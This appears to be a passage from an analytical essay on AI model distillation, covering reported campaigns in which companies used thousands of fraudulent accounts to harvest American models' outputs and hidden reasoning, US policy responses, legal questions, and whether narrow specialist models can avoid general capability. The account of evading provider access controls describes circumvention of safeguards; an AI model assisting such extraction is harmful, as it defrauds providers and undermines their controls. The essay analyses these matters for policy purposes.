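DeepSeek's interest in grading shows that a developer can want a restricted model's judgments as well as its text. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is the best evidence of continuing dependence, because a company that needed a teacher only once would have had little reason to switch so quickly.

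Later reports describe similar activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites Anthropic's finding that Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI disclosed a campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and found related activity among more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by July 28.

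These figures count attempts, and OpenAI published no success rate. It attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that a single group was behind all of it. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the attribution. Asianet Newsable reports that by November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

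The American models' outputs were very cheap, so the effort Chinese companies put into obtaining them doesn't prove that they couldn't manage without American teachers. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, at an assumed $10 per million tokens, the total bill would be about $160,000. Coding tasks often produce far more text, but even ten times as much would cost little compared with training a leading model. The campaigns show that the outputs were worth more to the companies than this bill, the trouble of running thousands of accounts and the risk of punishment combined, but not how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them.

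### Washington and Beijing

US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026 that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by The Straits Times.

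That same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that carried out covert, industrial-scale distillation and to place them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. In *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*, Güldoğan (2026) reports that Bessent supported open-source AI but said it "is not open season on American IP".

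The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had accused, and said the six had taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China rejected the accusations and promised countermeasures if the US government used them as a pretext to contain its development, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

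Nobody had officially proposed sanctions when that article appeared. When Reuters asked about the matter in November, the Commerce Department still pointed to Bessent's July statement. Chinese developers had asked their own industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection.

American companies also train on one another's outputs. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other, according to LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI. His testimony lends some support to China's claim that distillation is normal, but has no bearing on whether using fraudulent accounts to do it is normal.

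OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could solve the problem of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). The research organization RAND disagrees. Its *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that even measures that make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models substantially worse are unlikely to remove the incentive on their own, so broader policies might be needed. The low price of outputs makes RAND's position plausible. If a developer can save months of work by spending a few hundred thousand dollars, tripling the cost would barely affect the decision. Making the outputs useless for training would affect it, but customers who want good specialist models need the same outputs.

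### How much of China's progress depends on American models

If Chinese models caught up mainly by copying American ones, firmly restricting access should make them fall behind. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed, and the NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the six companies' strategy. Anthropic says more cautiously that the Chinese models' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

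These companies all have an interest in the answer. American companies want protection from cheaper rivals, and Anthropic, which has long supported limits on chip exports, uses the same argument to defend them. Chinese companies want credit for their engineering.

The agencies' evidence is also uneven. They list a dozen American models, including GPT-5, that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1, so DeepSeek can't have used it to train the original R1. Later updates of DeepSeek's models may explain part of this discrepancy. The agencies' claim that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of obtaining data is better supported.

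The volume of text doesn't settle the question either. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to train its own small students. Billions of tokens are also a tiny share of the trillions used to pretrain a large model. But a small amount of good text can improve a model a lot late in training, as it did for the model trained on fewer than 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Anthropic also counted only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

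A better test would be to watch what happens after access actually closes. OpenAI released its strengthened models on November 17, 2026, and if Chinese models began to fall behind over the next year, the US government's case would look stronger. But the government had announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips one day earlier, so a later slowdown would have two likely causes that would be hard to separate.

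### How the law treats derived models

The American suppliers' strongest legal claim is breach of contract, which they can bring only against someone who agreed to the contract. The September article in Tom's Hardware notes that some developers buy logs of other people's conversations with a model. These developers may never have accepted the supplier's terms.

Trade-secret law doesn't depend on a contract in the same way, but LawAI doubts that it reaches mass distillation, because each answer is something a legitimate customer could get, however many accounts the distiller uses. LawAI thinks the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning or token-level probabilities, but says there is no evidence of this. OpenAI's account of the July campaign shows that people at least tried to get hidden reasoning, and the company confirmed weaknesses that independent researchers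 had reported. A supplier would therefore probably have a better case over stolen reasoning traces than over ordinary answers, which are all that most specialized models need.

AI safety laws also raise the question of whether the developer of a derived model takes on the duties of a general model's maker. The European Union's AI Act counts computation used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as part of a model's training. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

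Few specialists come near that threshold. The hypothetical student with 3 billion parameters started from a base that took 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so its threshold would be a third of that, or 6 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning the student and having the teacher write the examples took about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 3,000 times less than the threshold. The developer would still have to obey any rules on the specialist's use, for example in hiring or medicine.

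The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers have since amended the act, which takes effect in January 2027, so the 2025 wording is only an example of how a law could cover such models. Even that wording would not have covered a specialized model whose training examples cost $500.

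### Open-weight teachers and saved answers

A supplier can cut off access to a hosted model by closing an account, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Those copies will keep working even if the supplier stops publishing new versions or releases them under stricter licences. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer of a specialized model who lost access to every closed model at that point would have had to use a teacher about as good as the best one available at the start of the year.

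Many developers already use open teachers by choice. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed ones. Thinking Machines, an American company, reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot, though accused of copying frontier models, apparently found a use for a much weaker teacher too, since the agencies' list of models it distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model that OpenAI gives away.

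These examples concern general models. Training one requires a more capable teacher than training a model to sort support tickets, so an open model that is good enough to help train Nemotron is almost certainly good enough to label the tickets.

However, several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and if the US government is right about how their developers made them, they depend on the closed American models they would replace. Effectively blocking access to those closed models could then lengthen the four-month lag to a year or more. Existing open models would remain available, so the restriction would mainly affect specialists that need new skills from their teachers.

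*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains that once a frontier model has demonstrated an ability, reproducing it tends to become cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Sytsma's concern is that dangerous abilities become steadily harder to contain. For the same reason, restricting access to a frontier model is unlikely to keep a fixed skill, such as reading invoices, out of other developers' reach for long.

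Developers who lose access to the teacher can also keep training on answers they saved. A company that bought 50,000 labelled examples while its account was open can train new specialists on them years later, starting from a better base model each time. The Chinese project that trained a Qwen model on o1's translated answers could reuse those examples without going back to OpenAI. But saved answers cover only the questions developers already asked, so they help least when the task changes.

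### A specialist with a frozen teacher

If a developer keeps a copy of one good teacher on its own machines but never gets a newer one, the specialist's language ability would hardly become outdated. Its facts would, but the developer could often correct this without a new teacher. When the company in the ticket example launches a product, the old teacher has no information about it, but the engineers can add a description of the product to the prompt and ask for labels as before. Similarly, a teacher frozen in 2026 could help train a contract checker on a law passed in 2028 if someone supplied the text of the law.

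Documentation won't give the specialist a skill that its teacher never had. For example, it won't turn a model that can fix a single function into one that can reorganize a large program. The developer could pay experts to write examples or let the specialist practise on tasks where a program can check the results, but both are slower than asking a newer model.

Some specialists also face opponents who keep improving. A filter for fraudulent emails has to cope with whatever models the fraudsters use, and a tool that looks for security holes has to find them before attackers do. If the fraudsters or attackers have newer models, a frozen teacher becomes less useful every year. Commercial rivalry has a similar effect on coding tools, which may be why MiniMax switched to Anthropic's new model so fast.

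An open-weight teacher's lag matters more to developers that retrain often. Suppose a developer always uses the newest teacher it can get, and open models trail closed ones by four months. If it retrains once a year, the teacher behind its current specialist will be six months out of date on average with closed models, or ten months with open ones. If it retrains every month, the averages are about two weeks and four and a half months. A developer that retrains yearly therefore loses fairly little by giving up closed models, while one that retrains monthly loses most of the benefit of retraining so often.

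Nobody seems to have measured how quickly real specialist models become outdated in this way. A company could measure this by training two copies of a specialist every few months, one with the original teacher and one with the latest, and testing both on new work. If the two kept performing equally well, the company would know that it had needed the general model only once.

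## Whether a specialists-only plan can avoid general capability

A company with a frozen teacher still has a general model on its machines. This hardly matters to a company that only wants its contract checker to keep working, but it matters a great deal to people who hope to cover the economy's tasks with specialists so that nobody has to build general capability. If the specialists can't exist without a general model, the plan seems to require the capability it was meant to avoid.

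### The objection in numbered steps

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A competitive portfolio of specialists needs a general teacher.
2. The teacher must keep pace with the frontier, or the portfolio stops being competitive.
3. Whoever has the teacher has general capability.
4. Therefore the plan doesn't avoid general capability.

"Teacher" includes base models here.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough to show that somebody must have a general model at some point, though developers could delete it once the specialists were finished. Showing that somebody must keep building stronger general models also requires premise 2, the claim about keeping pace. Even together, the three premises don't establish whether the public can use these general models or whether the models act on their own.

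AlphaFold doesn't refute the claim that a portfolio needs a general teacher, because the portfolio also has to cover everything else. Suppose it must cover 100 essential tasks, and each has a 95% chance of being feasible without a general model. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 are feasible is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. They surely aren't independent, since a cheap way to teach a narrow model English would help with most office work at once. If the tasks all succeeded or failed together, the probability would be 95%. Either way, the plan has to cover almost every task, and one important exception is enough to defeat it.

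The argument that a specialists-only plan needs general capability depends heavily on requiring the specialists to be competitive. People already do most of these tasks without AI, so if the portfolio lacks a specialist for one of them, that part of the economy stays roughly as it was. The lack becomes a problem when a rival uses a general model for the task. Likewise, if a law stopped everyone from building newer teacher models, a specialist would only have to compete with others made under the same law. The claim that the teacher must keep pace is therefore largely a prediction that somebody will break the law or operate outside its reach. Fraud filters are an exception, because their opponents are criminals who would ignore the law anyway.

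The premise about having the teacher is nearly true by definition for anyone who holds its weights, but it is false for a company that bought 50,000 answers from it and then closed its account. A company, or even a country, can avoid having a general model by buying answers from someone who has one, but someone in the world must still have one.

### Four things people might want to avoid

"Avoiding general capability" could mean any of four aims, and the dependence of specialists on a general teacher affects them differently.

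| Aim | Does the need for a general teacher defeat it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a general model | Yes, if even one essential task needs such a teacher |
| Nobody builds a general model stronger than today's | Only if the teacher must keep pace with the frontier |
| Nobody offers a general model to the public | No, because its owner can make specialists in private |
| Nobody lets a general model act autonomously | Mostly no, because a model can write and grade examples without acting on its own |

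Eliminating general models is already impractical, because people have downloaded so many copies that no government could be sure of deleting them all. Most advocates instead ask whether developers can stop at today's level of general capability.

The answer about autonomy has an exception for specialists that carry out tasks such as repairing software or booking travel. To train one, a developer needs records of someone doing those jobs. If a general model produces the records, it has to act, at least inside a test environment. In the logging procedure from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, it acts in a working product. To keep general models from acting in working products, a developer would have to pay people to make the records or confine the general model to simulations.

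Which aim is worth pursuing depends on the danger. If the worry is that criminals will use a general model, keeping it away from the public would help a lot, but it would do much less if the model's own developers can't control it.

### What the published proposals would restrict

Most well-known proposals to limit AI would still allow some general models. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defends what he calls Tool AI in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants to stop developers from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, though those with two would need much more care.

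Aguirre writes that companies already distil smaller, more specialized models from large ones because the large ones cost so much to run, and he expects limits on computation to encourage more of this. He also suggests that a developer with a fixed training budget might spend half of it on a general model and half on much stronger skills in a few areas. His plan therefore allows developers to train a general model and distil specialists from it.

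Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre proposes that the computation counted for a distilled model include the training of the larger model that supplied its data. Under this rule, the hypothetical 3-billion-parameter specialist would count as about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly all of it from the larger model. That is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP he proposes as a hard limit, but just above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which developers would have to report to a regulator. Someone who trained the specialist on $500 worth of purchased answers would have to file a report, although Aguirre would exempt narrow systems from his strictest liability rules.

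The counting rule would be most useful when the teacher model is outside the regulator's jurisdiction, because the teacher's computation would still count when a company imported its students. However, the regulator would have to know which model was the teacher, and developers often don't record that.

The campaign group ControlAI has a stricter plan, which aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. One condition is that AI systems don't improve other AI systems. Taken literally, that would forbid a general model from writing a specialist's training examples, so it would affect ordinary ticket sorters far more than Aguirre's rule would. Another would keep AI systems from becoming superhuman at general tasks, which leaves room for weaker general models. Aguirre says the plan would send all frontier development through a single international body.

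The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The letter is only a few sentences long and does not mention teacher models or models derived from them. A portfolio of specialist models could comply with the ban and still use any general model short of superintelligence.

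The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement that relies heavily on limits on training computation. The effect of such a limit on specialists depends on which computation counts. If each training run counts separately, developers could keep fine-tuning small models as long as somebody kept an old teacher model. If the teacher's computation counts too, as Aguirre suggests, a low limit could rule out most of today's text specialists.

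Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues instead propose a Scientist AI that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. It would have broad knowledge, so it could serve as the general teacher that specialists need, and it could label support tickets as well as any other general model. But a model trained on its answers could still learn to act. If a developer repeatedly asked Scientist AI what a skilled programmer would do next, the answers would be good training data for an autonomous programmer. A rule against autonomous general models would therefore also have to cover models trained on the outputs of non-autonomous ones.

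Goldfeder and colleagues want specialists for performance rather than safety, and their paper on Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence doesn't discuss distillation or teachers. Their goal is a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks people can't. They would judge it by how quickly it learns a new skill. Anyone who had such a system could give it any capability they wanted with a short training run, so the proposal doesn't serve any of the four aims, even though it rejects the word "general".

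### Building from scratch where possible

Developers could train specialists without a general model wherever that works, as DeepMind did for protein structures and weather. The main drawback is losing the savings from a shared base model and teacher. Some fields also lack the data or exact scoring that this approach requires.

A specialist model for difficult language work may need training so broad that it becomes a general model itself. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch and "without distillation from third-party models". The model solved 97.0% of the problems on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% of those on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. A developer can evidently reach a high standard in mathematics and code without an outside teacher model. But Microsoft did so by building its own general model, which has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of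 them active at a time, and works across science, mathematics and programming.

A narrower base model would be the obvious compromise, but a regulator would have to decide when the base had become general, and there is no agreed test for that. A model for lawyers would need English and a great deal of law, but also some medicine for negligence cases, some engineering for construction disputes and some accounting for tax. The regulator could test the model on unrelated tasks and require the developer to remove skills it doesn't need, but Michaud and his co-authors found that unwanted skills can be hard to remove.

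This approach therefore reduces how many specialists need a teacher, but doesn't reliably bring the number to zero. It would still be useful because independently trained specialists are less likely to share a fault. But if the goal is to have no general model at all, the plan fails even if 90% of the specialists are trained independently.

### Freezing the general models that exist

Developers could instead stop building stronger general models and use the existing ones as teachers. The plan would then avoid only general models stronger than today's, rather than all of them. This approach is cheap at first because the training is already paid for, and people can store the open-weight models indefinitely.

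Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that the largest models of GPT-4's time could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if developers stopped building bigger ones, as long as they kept refining and fine-tuning models of that size. This was one economist's guess, but today's general models are much more capable than GPT-4, so a freeze now would give up less than the one he imagined.

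The losses from a freeze would grow over time, mainly in skills that the frozen teacher lacks. If a new general model could design better batteries, the world under a freeze would get them later or have to rely on specialists built by hand. Aguirre accepts that slower medical progress would be a real drawback of his plan. He argues that waiting only delays the benefits, while rushing could lose everything. This is a good argument if the danger is as large as he thinks, but people who die of a disease in the meantime would never receive those benefits.

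Pressure to renew the teacher would probably increase every year, because cheating would become cheaper. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold a year. If general models improved at the same rate, a new teacher that cost $1 billion when the freeze began would cost about $10 million five years later. A government or a medium-sized company could afford that in secret. Aguirre expects that regulators may have to lower the limit on computation as methods improve.

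A freeze could also fail without anyone training a large new model from scratch. Frontier developers already train several copies of one base model for separate fields, then distil the copies into a single general model. Under a freeze, each copy would look like a permitted specialist, and training on tasks that can be scored exactly could make some of them better than the frozen teacher. Combining them might then produce a stronger general model. To prevent this, the rules would have to limit how broad a range of specialists could be merged, and inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden mergers from ordinary fine-tuning.

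### Keeping one general model under guard

A more controlled version would allow a single general model, perhaps under an international body, and use it only to make specialists. A hospital would send a task description and some examples to the guarded facility and get back a small trained model. The public would never have direct access to the general model. Drexler's 2019 report discusses a similar scenario, in which developers use an untrusted general system to produce compact ones.

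People with rare tasks would lose the most under a specialists-only plan. A specialist model is worth making only if people will use it many times. A hospital that reads a thousand scans a day could justify one, but a doctor with a single strange case would want to ask the general model. If the facility answered such questions, it would in effect be offering the general model to the public, but if it refused, people would lose much of what makes general models useful.

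The facility would be a target for thieves, since a stolen copy of the weights would end its monopoly. Rivals could also gradually acquire its model's skills through what it sold. If it supplied labelled examples, as providers do now, 16 orders of 50,000 would add up to 800,000, as many as DeepSeek used to train its small reasoning models. A rival would gain very little from 16 sets of support tickets, but might gain a lot from 16 well-chosen orders for mathematics and programming. Supplying finished specialists would be somewhat safer, though a customer could still use a specialist to write more examples of the task it was trained for.

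A hidden flaw in the guarded model could pass to every specialist it helped train, so it makes sense to build the specialists on a different base model. The facility's staff, or the governments overseeing them, would also have an advantage nobody else had. Aguirre worries about such concentration of power and suggests public or non-profit ownership with a charter to serve the public.

A monopoly would at least make it easier to refuse to build a stronger teacher model. A company that refuses today may lose its customers to a competitor that agrees, but the only legal supplier could refuse and keep them. This would last only while every major power accepted the monopoly. If one country suspected another of running its own model, both would want the shared teacher replaced or would leave the arrangement.

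### Accepting weaker specialists

The simplest reply is to drop the requirement that specialists be competitive. Developers would build whatever specialists they could without a general model, and people would do the remaining work. Of the four replies, only this one is compatible with having no general model at all.

The loss from a specialists-only plan would vary greatly by task. A company that uses AI to sort tickets would hardly notice the drop in accuracy. A software company would lose much more, because nobody has shown that a narrow model built without general pretraining can do what current coding agents do. Some of the loss would reach customers as higher prices and slower service, while some workers would keep jobs that AI would otherwise have taken.

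Competition is the plan's obvious weakness. A country that accepted weaker specialists would have to keep its companies from using stronger foreign ones, which would be hard because software crosses borders easily. Military uses would be even harder to restrict, since commanders are unlikely to accept a worse system on the promise that the other side has one too.

Weak specialists could also be bad for safety. One early critic of Drexler's scheme argued that services that reduce risk, such as helping people judge the consequences of a new technology, often need broad reasoning, while dangerous services may need to solve only one technical problem. Giving up general models could then remove many defences but leave the narrow tools for attack. Aguirre generally treats narrow systems leniently, but he thinks an expert virology model should probably face stricter rules even if it does nothing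 else and never acts by itself.

The critic's argument is plausible, but it doesn't apply everywhere. For example, a virus scanner and a model that detects new outbreaks in hospital records are both narrow and defensive. The argument also assumes that people can't supply the broad reasoning themselves, though they have had to do so for every earlier technology.

### The coordinator

Even if every specialist were narrow, some system would have to choose which one handles each request and combine the results. A small classifier could send a single well-defined job, such as reading a scan, to the right specialist without a general model.

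Planning a larger job is harder. If a company asks for help selling a product in Japan, the system has to identify the work involved, including translation, safety rules, tax, shipping and advertising. It also has to account for the possibility that the safety rules will change the product and therefore the advertisement. A coordinator that can do this for any request needs some knowledge of nearly every kind of work, even if it can't do the work itself.

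*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* describes two designs. In one, a language model talks to the user and decides which tools and smaller models to call, and the paper suggests that a large general model could do this. In the other, ordinary code controls every step, and all the language models could in principle be specialists, including the one that talks to the user. The code has no general capability and people can read it, but somebody has to write it for each kind of job. A portfolio of 100 specialists allows a million three-step sequences. Programmers could cover the few hundred sequences that customers use most and leave the rest to people.

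Coordination also has to be very reliable. If a coordinator picks the right specialist 97% of the time and a job takes 20 steps, it picks correctly at every step only about 54% of the time. A general model may be better at noticing and recovering from mistakes, which gives developers a reason to use one as the coordinator even when every other part is specialized.

They could distil the coordinator too, much as the Shanghai researchers and Meituan did with GPT-4o's plans. That would remove the general model from daily use, but the coordinator would still depend on a general teacher, like any other specialist.

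Another early critic of Drexler's scheme argued that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Drexler's defenders replied that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services and that people could limit the information each one receives. Whether that works depends on how well planning divides into separate parts, and nobody has tried it at the scale of an economy.

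In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre accepts that the complete system would be highly general and highly capable, although no component would come close to general intelligence and people could monitor the messages between components. Goldfeder and his co-authors likewise want engineers to design the coordination deliberately. If the portfolio works as its advocates hope, the world will have general capability, and the plan can only keep it out of any single model. That achieves less than avoiding general capability altogether, but it is still useful if people can inspect the connections and switch off individual parts.

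### Paying for the frontier or undercutting it

Specialists could also increase or decrease funding for new general models. Their developers pay general-model companies for answers, which helps fund the next training run. But once a specialist is working, its owner stops paying for a general model to do the same job.

The second effect looks much larger for a busy specialist. The developer of the hypothetical 3-billion-parameter student paid the teacher's provider $500. At the large model's prices in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, $1.90 to $7.70 per thousand decisions, the provider would lose more than that $500 in revenue once the student had made 65,000 to 263,000 decisions. By 10 million decisions, it would have lost $19,000 to $77,000. Sales of training examples alone would hardly pay for a frontier model, because bringing in $1 billion would take two million $500 orders.

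*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. If most companies moved their repetitive calls to small models, as the paper recommends, general-model providers would lose much of their routine work but keep the hard and unusual requests.

Rival developers can also undercut frontier laboratories. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on synthetic data from richer laboratories' models as one way for laboratories with little compute to get more out of it. The richer laboratory then has less time to recover its costs before a cheaper competitor arrives.

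Even so, spending on frontier models may not fall. Cheap specialists may lead companies to use AI for many more jobs, and each new job produces some requests that only a large model can handle. A provider whose processors are already full may be glad to lose its least profitable work. It can also sell specialists itself, as OpenAI does by offering distillation tools to its customers, or spend more on its next model to stay ahead of specialists that copy the current one. Investors who expect enormous returns from the first very capable system may not care much about revenue from support tickets.

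When specialists undercut general models, the next general model becomes harder to finance. That helps a plan meant to prevent any general model stronger than today's, but it would hurt a plan that relies on better teachers every few years, because the specialists would take customers from the companies that build those teachers. Governments could pay for the teacher instead, as they might under the guarded monopoly, but taxpayers would then be funding the general model that the plan's supporters had hoped to avoid.
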